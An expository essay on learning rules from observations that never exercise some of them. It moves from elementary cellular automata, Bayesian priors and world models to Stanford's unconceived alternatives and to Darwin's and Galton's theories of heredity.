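# Learning the rules of a world from observations that never exercise some of them

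## What it means for observations never to exercise a rule

Any learner, whether a scientist, an animal or a computer program, infers general rules about its surroundings from the situations it has met and relies on them in situations it has not. But the same evidence can fit several incompatible theories, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. This happens, for example, when a rule applies only under conditions that have never come up. Every version of the rule then fits the observations, so a learner that has predicted all of them correctly may still have the rule wrong.

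### A row of cells

A simple example of a world is a long row of cells, each live (1) or dead (0). At each time step, a cell's new state depends only on its own current state and the states of its left and right neighbours. Three cells with two states each make eight patterns, so a table with one outcome for each pattern determines everything that can happen in this world. Each outcome can be live or dead, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Mathematicians call such worlds elementary cellular automata and number them using Stephen Wolfram's scheme, in which the outcomes for the patterns from 111 down to 000 are read as an eight-digit binary number.

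Now suppose that in every observed row, at least two dead cells separate any two live cells. Only four patterns can occur in such a row: 000, 001, 010 and 100. The observer finds that 010 gives live and the other three give dead, so nothing ever changes. Four of the table's eight entries are still blank. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill them, and all sixteen reproduce the observations without error.

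| Pattern | In the record | Rule 4 | Rule 76 | Rule 204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | never occurs | dead | dead | live |
| 110 | never occurs | dead | live | live |
| 101 | never occurs | dead | dead | dead |
| 100 | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| 011 | never occurs | dead | live | live |
| 010 | live | live | live | live |
| 001 | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| 000 | dead | dead | dead | dead |

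Under Rule 4, only isolated cells survive. Under Rule 204, every cell keeps its state. Rule 76 is the same as Rule 204 except that a live cell between two live neighbours dies. Two live cells side by side both die under Rule 4 but survive under the other two rules.

A system's *learned dynamics* are the rules it has inferred for how states of its environment follow from earlier states and actions. An *unexercised rule* is one whose triggering conditions never occurred in the observations, such as the entry for 110. A *candidate* is a complete set of rules that agrees with every observation so far; the spaced cells leave sixteen. *Coverage* is the range of situations and actions in the observations, here four patterns out of eight. A *distinguishing case* is a situation in which two candidates produce different results. Rule 4 and Rule 204 differ on three patterns, 111, 110 and 011.

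A longer record does not help, because a spaced row reproduces itself under all sixteen tables and every later row therefore contains the same four patterns as the first. Other spaced rows would add nothing either. Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, points out that two consecutive rows are enough to read the rule off as a look-up table, provided that the first contains every pattern. A random row will do so once its length is of the order of n2ⁿ, where n is the number of cells that feed into each outcome. With three inputs that comes to a few dozen cells, so a single step of a short random row can be enough to determine the whole rule.

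Some worlds stop exercising a rule even if nobody arranges the spacing. Meunier (2014), in *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata*, worked through dozens of these rules and found several whose behaviour changes after a step or two. Under Rule 4, every live cell has only dead neighbours after one step, whatever the first row looked like, and nothing changes from then on. Under Rule 76, the pattern 111 disappears after the first step and cannot come back, so the world then behaves exactly like one governed by Rule 204. An observer who starts watching a Rule 76 world after that step can confirm seven of the eight entries, but can never learn by watching that the middle one of three live cells dies.

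### What the prior does

A Bayesian learner gives each table a probability before looking at anything. This is the *prior*. It then multiplies each probability by how likely that table made the observations, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*. The tables here involve no chance, so the multiplier is 0 for a table that conflicts with the record and 1 for a table that agrees with it. All sixteen candidates get a 1, and it follows that

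P(Rule 4 | record) / P(Rule 204 | record) = P(Rule 4) / P(Rule 204).

The observations rule out 240 tables and leave the relative odds of the other sixteen unchanged from the prior. A learner whose prior makes Rule 204 nine times as likely as Rule 4 will still have those odds after a million rows.

The learner's belief about a blank entry therefore depends on its prior. Suppose it treats the eight entries as independent and each outcome as equally likely. Every table starts with probability 1/256, and each of the sixteen remaining candidates ends with probability 1/16. Eight of those candidates have 110 giving live, so the probability that 110 gives live is one half. This is the same as before any observations, and it won't change however many more observations leave 110 blank, although it can look like a cautious estimate that more data would sharpen.

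Suppose instead that the learner assumes the world's rules stay the same when left and right are swapped. Then 110 and 011 must have the same outcome, which leaves eight of the sixteen tables, including rules 4, 76 and 204. If the eight are equally likely, each blank entry is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Under this assumption, one observation of 011 would also settle 110, but neither entry can be settled this way here because neither pattern has been observed.

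Stronger assumptions determine the whole table. If a cell's next state depends only on its current state, then the outcome for 010 applies to every live cell and the outcome for 000 to every dead one, which leaves only Rule 204. If the true table has the fewest live outcomes consistent with the record, only Rule 4 remains. Both assumptions are simple and fit every observation, but they give opposite answers whenever two live cells touch.

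This also applies to worlds other than rows of cells. Observations provide evidence about an unexercised rule only if we assume some connection between it and the exercised rules. They can sometimes refute such an assumption. For example, if 001 and 100 had given different outcomes, the rules could not have been left-right symmetric. But without a further assumption of the same kind, observations cannot show that an assumption that held among the exercised rules also holds among the rest.

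A learner that uses no explicit probabilities needs some other *inductive bias*, meaning anything that makes it prefer one candidate over others that fit the data equally well. This can be as simple as a default setting. In *Inductive Inference of Cellular Automata*, Kutrib, Raucci and colleagues (2026) give procedures that build an automaton compatible with a finite set of data whenever one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the data. Their automata may leave blank any table entry that the data never use. They remark that one can complete the table by letting the cell keep its state, "or any arbitrary target". For the spaced cells, keeping the state gives Rule 204 and a default of "dead" gives Rule 4, so the choice of default fixes half of the world's laws.

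In a neural network, nobody writes an explicit rule for cases the training data doesn't cover. The architecture, starting weights and training procedure together determine what the network does in those cases, and the result can be hard to predict. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report that a video-predicting network given a maze absent from its training data may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from that data.

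### Noise, small samples and untestable rivals

An unexercised rule is easy to confuse with other reasons for being unsure. Asking whether more data of the same kind would help is one way to tell them apart.

Suppose the rule is noisy, so that 010 gives live only nine times in ten. No table can then predict every step, but with enough sightings the observed frequency gets arbitrarily close to nine in ten. *Cellular Automata* (2026) sets out the usual method for automata that involve chance, which is to choose the probabilities that make the data most likely. These are the observed frequencies for each pattern, with some smoothing. A pattern with no sightings has no observed frequency, so its estimate comes entirely from the smoothing. A common version adds one imaginary sighting of each outcome, which gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. A pattern that behaves like a fair coin and has been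 seen ten thousand times gets the same estimate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how learned predictions can lead to unsafe decisions. They treat a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its actual errors as a fault, and expect it above all where data are sparse. Uncertainty due to chance in the environment is not a fault, since it remains even under a correct model.

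Small samples are a milder problem. If 010 has come up three times in a noisy world, the estimate for it is poor, but each further row improves it.

At the other extreme, no observation could separate the rivals. For example, someone might propose that every cell also has a colour that nobody can see and that affects nothing. No arrangement of cells would count for or against this idea. Observations can, however, separate the sixteen tables. If two live cells sit side by side with dead cells around them, the next step rules out all but four of the tables. Philosophers call this kind of underdetermination transient, since further evidence could remove it. But the evidence has to be of a new kind, and waiting may never supply it.

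### How a modern system comes to have learned dynamics

Some systems learn their dynamics explicitly. The older tradition is system identification, in which engineers estimate the equations of a machine from records of its behaviour. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard linear case,

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + wₜ,

where s is the state, a the action and w random noise, and least-squares regression recovers the unknown matrices A and B from recorded states and actions. The same blank can open up here. If the recorded action was always zero, the term B aₜ vanishes from every observation, and any B whatever fits the data. The newer tradition is the world model, which Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, define by its task: given a current state and an action, predict the next state. Today this is usually a large neural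 network, and the "state" may be a frame of video or an internal code for one.

Other systems learn dynamics even though nobody set out to model them. A policy (a procedure that selects actions) may be trained only to imitate human demonstrations, but it can act well only if it reflects something of how the world responds. As Zhu notes, the text that language models learn to continue is full of events, actions and consequences, so predicting the next word indirectly trains them in what follows from what. Neither a policy nor a language model has a table that someone could check for blank entries.

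Actions make coverage harder to judge than it was in the row of cells. Wang and colleagues observe that a dataset may hold many observations of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action in it. A situation is *on-policy* if a system's actual behaviour leads to it, and *off-policy* if only some other behaviour would. If an agent places live cells and always spaces them out, the pattern 110 is off-policy because it has two live cells side by side.

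In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a short proposition about the simplest form of this problem. Suppose the action in the data always depends on the context in a fixed way, a = π(x), so that each context x comes with only one action. For any predictor f(x, a) of the outcome, define a second predictor, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores the action it receives and assumes the usual one. The two give the same output on every recorded example, so they have exactly the same error, and the data provide no reason to prefer the one that responds to actions. The proposition shows only that a predictor that ignores actions can fit the data equally well. Xu, Hu and colleagues note that a trained network need not learn such a predictor, since information from related contexts may still support sensible predictions about actions nobody tried.

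Some robot models still come close to this situation. Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues tested a released model that assigned an average value of 0.603 to successful action sequences and 0.601 to failed ones. After more training on the original data, the averages were 0.605 and 0.602. When they added altered versions of successful actions, running each one to check its outcome, the averages became 0.582 and 0.300. The original data included some failures, so coverage was thin rather than absent. But as with the spaced cells, adding a different kind of case changed the results far more than more training on the same data did.

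Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, compared five pretrained robot models with a baseline that predicts no movement by copying the first frame of the video. The best model's error in predicting object motion was only 10.4% below the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models tended to leave objects near their starting positions even when the gripper had pushed or turned them, a default similar to Rule 204. The lack of failures in the training data is probably not the whole explanation, though. For the one model whose results the paper breaks down this way, the error was nearly as high on clips without a failure (8.67) as on clips with one (9.44).

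Errors of this kind matter most when a system uses its dynamics to plan. A planner compares actions, including ones that nobody has tried, and picks the one with the best predicted result. Wang and colleagues explain that this search favours the most optimistic predictions, and that where there are no relevant data, an optimistic prediction may just be a default that happens to be favourable.

When observations never exercise a rule, every candidate for that rule fits them, so fit can't determine how confident the system, or anyone relying on it, should be about the rule. Whether an agent achieves its goal can depend on a rule that was never exercised. For example, an agent that wants many live cells may need such a rule to know whether to pack them together or space them out. Even the meaning of some goals is unclear, because two interpretations can agree in every case observed so far but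 differ in one that nobody has encountered.

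## Philosophical arguments about theories that fit the same evidence

Philosophers have argued for well over a century about how strongly to believe a theory when other theories fit the same evidence. Most were thinking of theories about light, gravity or heredity. Some of their arguments apply only to theories about things nobody can observe, but others also apply to theories about a row of cells.

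### Holist and contrastive underdetermination

A hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, pointed out that a physicist must first combine it with assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else. If the prediction then fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Philosophers call this *holist* underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they tried the same thing and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist,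 and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity.

*Contrastive* underdetermination is about which theory the evidence favours. John Stuart Mill described it in *A System of Logic*, where he warned against believing a hypothesis just because it accounts for everything known. Two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do so, he wrote, and there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. Duhem made the same point about experiments on the speed of light in water, which seemed to decide whether light was made of particles or waves. Even if the experiments refuted the particle theory, they could not prove the wave theory, because light might be something else.

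The spaced cells raise the contrastive problem, because the observer has to decide which of sixteen tables to believe when no prediction has failed. The holist problem of which assumption to blame can appear later, if a prediction fails when two live cells touch. It is easy to solve in the row of cells, because each outcome depends on a single entry. It is harder for a robot that pushes a cup and tips it over, because the robot may have been wrong about the friction, the cup's weight or what its camera showed.

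Philosophers often explain contrastive underdetermination by comparing it to drawing a curve through points. Suppose the curve f passes through points at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Then so does

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at every one of those points. A new point rules out infinitely many curves and leaves infinitely many others. But scientists seldom arrive at a fundamental theory by fitting curves, so, as the encyclopedia entry notes, nothing follows directly about how many rivals a real theory has. The comparison also makes the problem look more hopeless than it sometimes is. The spaced cells leave only sixteen candidates, and one row containing the four missing patterns would reduce them to one.

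Nelson Goodman offered a closer comparison. In the version in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a doughnut is "schmelicious" if it is delicious before 2028 and inedible from then on. Every good doughnut so far supports "all doughnuts are schmelicious" just as well as "all doughnuts are delicious". The change to inedible is an unexercised rule triggered by a date. Goodman thought we prefer "delicious" because the word is entrenched in our language, which makes the preference an inductive bias.

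### Theories that no observation could separate

Much of the debate concerns a more extreme case, that of *empirically equivalent* theories, which make the same predictions about everything observable. Bas van Fraassen's standard example is Newton's mechanics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws give the same predictions if it is drifting at a constant velocity. No measurement could distinguish among the infinitely many possible velocities. Van Fraassen holds that science need only aim for theories that are right about everything observable, which he calls *empirically adequate*, and a theory can meet that aim even if it has an equivalent rival.

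André Kukla offered recipes for turning any theory T into a rival that fits the same evidence. One rival holds that T's observable consequences are true although T itself is false. Another holds that the world obeys T while somebody is watching and some other theory when nobody is. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that these are versions of Descartes' evil demon, which cast doubt on every belief equally and so pose no special problem for science. The drifting universes have a different weakness. As Sample (2015) explains in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, they come from adding an untestable claim to a theory that works just as well without it.

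Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin doubted that equivalence matters much. Instruments improve and background assumptions change, so theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later. Even if they don't, one may have more support, for instance because it follows from a broader theory that has separate evidence. Those who think the problem is real reply to the point about instruments that the problem remains as long as a theory has some equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival changes.

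John Earman thought Laudan and Leplin had dismissed the problem too quickly. Using Bayesian methods, he showed that it arises for hypotheses stated in a richer language than the evidence, and he gave two examples from cosmology. One replaces Newton's gravitational field with curved spacetime, though John Norton regards this as the same theory in different notation. The other is that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart. Earman suspected only a lack of imagination keeps us from finding many more examples. Most philosophers of science disagree, since all the convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics.

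An unexercised rule requires none of this. Rule 4 and Rule 204 make different predictions about two adjacent live cells, and the evidence fits both only because no observed row contains such a pair. Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, consider rivals of this kind the more serious problem, because they threaten empirical adequacy as well as truth. A theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about all observable events, including those that haven't happened yet. Someone who believes only in what can be observed, and not in atoms, therefore avoids the problem of the drifting universes but can still be wrong about the next row.

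Laudan and Leplin's point about indirect support does apply here. Evidence for a broader theory could support left-right symmetry, for example, but extending the symmetry to the missing patterns would still need justification. Belot (2022) argues more generally in *Gravity and GRACE* that underdetermination gives good reason to doubt that, as relevant data accumulate, scientific methods lead ever closer to the truth on every question within their reach.

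### Stanford's New Induction

The term *transient underdetermination* comes from Lawrence Sklar. A single case of it seems harmless, since one can withhold judgement until more evidence comes in. Stanford argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), and at length in a 2006 book, that such cases recur. On his view, whenever we have to decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably a serious rival that the evidence supports just as well and that nobody has thought of. He calls these rivals *unconceived alternatives*.

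His evidence is the history of science, so he calls the argument the New Induction. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated every rival they could think of.
2. This is reliable only if they thought of all the serious rivals.
3. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious rivals that the evidence of their day supported equally well.
4. Present scientists are probably in the same position.
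5. So we should not believe present theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

Stanford's main cases are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He accepts reasoning by elimination when we have good reason to think we have listed every possibility. For example, if one of five people in a locked house committed a murder and four have alibis, the fifth did it. He objects to using elimination to support theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter or the distant past, where we have little reason to think the list is complete.

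Stanford's New Induction resembles the older pessimistic induction, which infers that present theories will turn out false because many successful past theories did. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, points out that the older argument generalises over theories, which are hard to count, while Stanford's generalises over scientists and what they failed to imagine.

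### Objections to the New Induction

Philip Kitcher saw no reason to doubt our best theories until someone produced a rival. "Give us a rival explanation," he demanded, and we'll consider whether it is serious enough to worry about. Stanford agrees that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, but he thinks the historical record makes it more than a mere possibility. For an unexercised rule, anyone can meet Kitcher's demand by writing down Rule 204, but it is difficult to decide whether such a rival is serious.

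Magnus shows how hard this can be with an example from 1785, when everything physicists had observed moved slowly enough for the effects of relativity to be negligible. They could not have shown by experiment that Newton's rules for relating the measurements of moving observers were right and Einstein's wrong. Magnus nevertheless denies that the two were equally well confirmed. By the standards of 1785, effects that depend on how close an object comes to the speed of light would have been a sceptical fantasy. Stanford counts a theory as serious if a real scientific community eventually accepts it. Magnus answers that if we woke up one day outside a computer simulation, we would accept that we had been living in one, but that this doesn't make the idea serious now.

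Magnus may well be right about what physicists in 1785 were entitled to believe. But their observations had not exercised the rule for high speeds, and Newton's predictions for fast particles were wrong even if physicists were entitled to believe them. Anyone who relies on a rule outside the range of past observations needs it to be true there, and what seems plausible at the time may be a poor guide to whether it is.

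According to Sample, Stanford has two replies to critics who stress historical context. First, he chose cases from a short period in which the scientists shared their main assumptions, so a change of standards should not explain what they missed. Second, even if context does explain it, we have a context too, which presumably keeps us from thinking of other theories. Sample finds the cases inconclusive unless Stanford explains what held Darwin back, since it might have been something peculiar to Darwin.

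Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected that Stanford's evidence is about individuals, and that a large community with plenty of time may find what each member misses. Stanford replied that the range of serious theories seems to have no clear boundary, so no finite search can be trusted to exhaust it. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that the historical cases do not support this reply, just as people's failure to notice tigers does not show that there are always more tigers. The cases are also a biased sample, because they are successive theories of the same phenomena. At most one of them can agree with present science, so the rest were bound to be judged false. If serious theories are scarce, each past failure makes the present theory more likely to be true, because fewer rivals remain.

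This leaves premise 4 without much support. Ruhmkorff admits that the other side's case is also incomplete, because fully believing a theory by elimination seems to require some reason to think that no serious rivals remain, and nobody has given one. For an unexercised rule, however, we know that rivals exist because we can count the sixteen tables, and their number does not depend on the history of heredity.

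Philosophers also disagree about whether scientific communities have become better at finding rival theories, as Muntean (2022) describes in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*. Godfrey-Smith points to larger and better-connected communities as a reason to think they have, and Michael Devitt points to steadily improving methods. In a 2015 paper, Stanford granted that today's scientists are better at testing theories, but argued that their institutions favour orthodoxy and make them worse than their predecessors at conceiving fundamentally new ones.

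Anjan Chakravartty called the New Induction a red herring. He argued that anyone who believes in present science already needs an answer to the pessimistic induction. A popular answer is to believe only the parts of a theory that account for its success, since these tend to survive when the theory is replaced. If this works, it also resolves the problem of unconceived alternatives, because future theories will contain the same parts. Stanford objects that we can identify those parts only in hindsight.

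Magnus adds that other answers to the pessimistic induction do not answer the New Induction. For example, a long list of discoveries that nobody has overturned would count against the pessimistic induction, but it would not show that the discoverers had considered every serious rival. He also thinks we should expect scientists to miss some alternatives, because they make progress by working within a shared framework without stopping to survey them all. But he accepts the New Induction only case by case, for theories that rest on eliminating rivals from a list whose completeness is doubtful.

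Chakravartty's strategy is less reassuring for someone who relies on learned dynamics. An observer who believes Rule 204 in a Rule 76 world has seven of the eight entries right, and all seven will survive any later correction. But the eighth entry, for three live cells in a row, is wrong, and a plan that depends on it may fail.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

Van Fraassen had raised a related worry without appealing to history. When scientists infer that the best available explanation is true, they choose among the explanations someone has thought of. These may all be false, in which case the chosen one is only the best of a "bad lot". Peter Lipton replied that ranking theories depends on background theories, so anyone who trusts scientists to rank correctly must also accept that their background theories are roughly true. This is a good reply to general scepticism, but it helps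 less with an unexercised rule, because background theories can be accurate enough to rank explanations of what we have observed and still be wrong about what we haven't.

So how much does it tell us if people look for a rival and find none? Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, derives a simple formula. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a theory has no equally well-supported serious rival, and let s be the probability that the search would find such a rival if there was one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that there is no rival becomes

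1 / [1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)].

With p = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this comes to about 0.71, so a good search can make up for a low starting value. With s = 0, it stays at 0.2. Dellsén suggests four signs that s is high: the subject is not too alien to ordinary thinking, scientists are open to new approaches, the community is large and skilled, and the theory has been around for a long time. Many present theories do better on the last two than the discarded theories in Stanford's sample, which weakens the inference from past theories to present ones.

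Dellsén concedes that Newtonian mechanics is an exception, since it had a fairly large community and a long history but still turned out to have a rival. It also had rules for very high speeds that nobody had tested. The four signs indicate how hard people have looked for other theories, but they don't measure coverage directly. A community can look hard for two centuries while observing only slow objects.

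*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves a more general result. Part of the motivation was string theory, where decisive experiments are far beyond present technology and some physicists cite the lack of alternatives as a reason for confidence. Let T be the claim that a theory is empirically adequate, F the fact that scientists have searched for an alternative and found none, and Y the unknown number of alternatives. An alternative must fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments, as the rival tables for the spaced cells do.

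The proof assumes that F bears on T only through Y, and that the difficulty of the problem is independent of Y. More alternatives must never make a failed search more likely, nor make T more likely, and greater difficulty must never make a failed search less likely. Finally, for at least two values of Y that have some probability, the smaller one must make both T and a failed search strictly more likely. It then follows that

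P(T | F) > P(T).

This still holds if the number of alternatives might be infinite, provided it isn't certain to be infinite and the same assumptions extend to that case. A failed search for alternatives is therefore evidence for the theory when the search was more likely to fail if there were few alternatives than if there were many, and the theory is more likely to be adequate if there are few.

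However, a failed search for alternatives may support a theory very little, because a search can also fail when the problem is too hard. Suppose that there are either no alternatives or many, with equal probability, and that the theory is adequate with probability 0.9 if there are none and 0.1 if there are many. Before the search, the probability that the theory is adequate is 0.5. If the problem is easy, so that a search would miss all of many alternatives only 20% of the time, failure raises this probability to 0.77. If the problem is hard, and a search would miss them all 95% of the time, failure raises it only to 0.51. If we think the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, failure raises the probability that the theory is adequate to 0.61, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard slightly more, from 0.5 to 0.62. Dawid and his co-authors recognise this limitation and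 do not claim that the support is generally large.

Tushar Menon argued that the no alternatives argument gives a theory significant support only if one picks implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable priors are plausible in a research field with a record of success. In *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, Van Basshuysen objected that the proof cannot convince empiricists unless they already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory.

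The argument does not apply to the spaced cells, because a search for alternatives immediately finds fifteen. Observing a million more spaced rows, all as predicted, would not count as a failed search, because all sixteen tables predict them.

### How a machine learner can miss an alternative

Stanford's induction is about human scientists, so it gives no direct evidence about computer programs. But a program can miss an alternative theory in several ways, and not all of them support the same part of his argument.

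The alternative may be missing from the program's *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can represent. Suppose a designer builds in the assumption that a cell's next state depends only on its current state, so that only Rule 204 fits the spaced cells. If the world follows Rule 4 and two live cells meet and die, every rule in the class conflicts with the record, and a Bayesian learner can't compute a posterior. This case is the closest match to an unconceived alternative, and it supports premise 3, that the list of rivals leaves out serious ones. Unlike a scientist's imagination, a hypothesis class is sometimes written down, so people can check what it leaves out without induction from history.

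The designer can let the program consider all 256 tables, which leaves nothing out if the world is an elementary cellular automaton. But the problem recurs if each outcome really depends on five cells, because there are then 2³² possible tables, or about four billion. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes a similar point about programs that search for scientific laws. People have usually given these programs the basic concepts that the final theory needs, and the search does not solve the harder problem of finding those concepts and knowing when they are the right ones. To that extent, widening the class may only move the problem elsewhere, as Stanford's claim of recurrence would lead us to expect.

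The program may instead represent Rule 4 but give it a prior of one in a million. Somebody has then conceived of the rule, so this case does not support premise 3. It is transient underdetermination in which all the confidence comes from the prior. The dispute about 1785 was over whether such a prior is reasonable. A low prior does less lasting harm than a missing rule, because one observation of two neighbouring live cells dying eliminates Rule 204 and can make Rule 4 the most probable rule.

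The program may also be able to represent the alternative, without being biased against it, but never find it. A program that stops at the first table that fits will miss fifteen others that also fit. With three inputs it could easily check every table, but with seven there are 2¹²⁸, far too many to list. This supports the claim that individual searchers are unreliable, the part of Stanford's case that Ruhmkorff accepts for the sake of argument. Godfrey-Smith's objection also applies, since many searches from different starting points may find what one of them misses. More searches will help much less, though, if they all share the same bias.

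In this setting, researchers can measure what Dellsén had to estimate from social history, because they can build small worlds in which they know all the rival theories and count how many a program finds. *HypoSpace* (2025) is a benchmark of this general kind. It tests whether programs can produce a set of hypotheses when more than one fits the evidence. If a program scored high, its failure to find a rival theory would be stronger evidence that none exists, at least in worlds like those in the test.

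When a neural network gives a wrong answer because it is missing a rule, it can be hard to tell whether the network couldn't represent the rule, training favoured a different one, or the search never reached it. A large network can often represent the missing rule, and the same training procedure determines both which rules the network favours and which it ever reaches. Someone who sees only the wrong answer may not know whether to enlarge the network, change its training or search more widely.

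Some researchers hope that machine learning will find alternatives that people miss. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that alternatives go unconceived partly because of human habits of thought, which a machine need not share. They propose training generative models on the available evidence and using them to produce possibilities that scientists have not explored. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more broadly that fields such as cosmology and genetics have enormous numbers of possible models, and that scientists, guided by intuition, have explored only the subsets that looked promising.

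If such programs do find serious theories that people overlooked, premise 4 becomes weaker, because present science would no longer search as past science did. Spelda and Stritecky also expect the extra possibilities to reduce underdetermination, but this does not follow for an unexercised rule. A model trained on spaced rows relies on its inductive bias to generate an output for the pattern 110. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that the choice of model and settings leaves the result underdetermined. A longer list of candidate theories is useful because it shows where their predictions differ. Someone who had considered only Rule 204 might keep watching spaced cells, but comparing it with Rule 4 suggests putting two live cells side by side.

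## Historical cases in which an untested assumption was put to the test

Anyone with a row of cells can quickly put two live ones side by side and see what happens. Scientists and engineers have often waited decades for a comparable test, and sometimes it came by accident. In some cases hardly anyone had thought of the rival theory, while in others people knew about it but thought it too unlikely to check.

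### Three theories of heredity

Stanford drew his New Induction mainly from Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who tried to explain heredity before anyone could observe what passes from parent to child. They knew that children resemble their parents, that a trait can skip a generation and that some animals regrow lost limbs. Like most biologists then, Darwin also believed that parents can pass on changes they acquire during life.

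Darwin's theory, *pangenesis*, accounted for all of this. It proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which nobody had ever seen. Gemmules spread through the body, multiply and collect in the eggs and sperm, and in the offspring they develop into cells like the ones they came from. They can lie dormant for generations, so a grandparent's trait can return. A part of the body that has changed through use sends out changed gemmules, so the offspring inherit the change. Romanes counted seven assumptions in the theory in *An Examination of Weismannism* (1893).

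Darwin's theory of pangenesis assumes that the parts of a parent's body produce the corresponding parts of the child's. But parent and child may be alike because the same hereditary material built both, just as two copies of a book match because the same press printed them. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Darwin failed to conceive of such *common-cause* theories, which include modern genetics.

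Someone who rejects a theory can usually say what it is and what is wrong with it. The best evidence that Darwin could not yet do this for a theory of this kind is his reply when his cousin Galton sent him one in 1875. In that letter, *To Francis Galton*, Darwin wrote that he could "not fully grasp, only here & there conjecture" where they differed. He asked where Galton's theory put all the gemmules that go into the sperm a male produces over its lifetime, as if Galton's theory, like Darwin's, needed gemmules from all over the body.

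In the same letter, Darwin also gave reasons for disagreeing. He thought that use and disuse changed what animals passed on, and new cases he had collected, probably of inherited injuries, left him without "a shadow of doubt". If genuine, these cases would have counted against Galton. About six weeks later, after his son George had explained the differences to him, Darwin wrote that he still believed every part of the body sent out gemmules. By then he was at least partly rejecting the alternative, because of evidence that turned out to be bad.

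Romanes, a younger colleague, goes further, reporting that he discussed the matter with Darwin from 1874 and spent more than five years on experiments under Darwin's guidance. According to Romanes, the idea that hereditary material passes down unaltered by the body was "present to Darwin's mind as a logically possible alternative", and Darwin wanted to rule it out by experiment. Romanes was writing almost twenty years after those conversations began, when Weismann had made the idea famous, and he never published the experiments, which all failed. Still, his account makes it unlikely that Darwin never conceived of the idea at all. Darwin probably knew that such a theory was possible but never worked out how much it could explain.

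Novick and Scholl show in *Presume It Not* that Darwin was privately confident of pangenesis before it was tested, but most other biologists were not. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it tied together many facts, but objected that all its elements were inferences and none was proven. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made much the same complaint. Both wanted evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said they did, beyond the fact that they would explain heredity if they existed. Novick and Scholl call this standard the *vera causa* ("true cause") ideal.

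Galton had tried to test pangenesis directly. Pearson (1924), his biographer, prints a letter of December 1869 in which Galton asks Darwin for help finding rabbits of distinct breeds. Galton transfused blood from one breed into another and then bred from the recipients, expecting foreign gemmules to show up in the young, but none did. Darwin answered in 1871 that he had never said gemmules travelled in the blood. This is Duhem's problem again, because the experiment refuted a combination of assumptions and Darwin gave up the one about blood.

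Galton held that a fertilised egg contains a large stock of "germs", which he called the *stirp*. He thought that a few of them develop into the body, while the rest stay dormant and supply the next generation. He reasoned that if a child has its father's eyes and its mother's mouth, the two features must have had separate origins. Since children inherit even microscopic peculiarities, he concluded that the smallest parts of the body have separate origins too.

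Ruhmkorff lists two possibilities that, on Stanford's account, Galton missed. One is that whether a hereditary unit takes effect might depend on which other units are present. The other is that the hereditary material might direct the building of an organ without itself turning into the organ. Galton presents separate origins as following from the facts and mentions no other explanation. His silence suggests that he failed to conceive of one, but it is weaker evidence than Darwin's admission that he was baffled. Galton also had at least part of the first idea, since he supposed that the germs' affinities and repulsions for one another determine how the body is organised.

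Galton's theory had trouble explaining the familiar fact that children resemble their parents. If the germs that develop are used up and only dormant ones pass on, a parent's visible traits come from germs that the child mostly does not receive. Parents and children would then look alike only if the dormant germs closely matched the developed ones, and Galton could not say why they would. By 1889 he had quietly dropped the idea.

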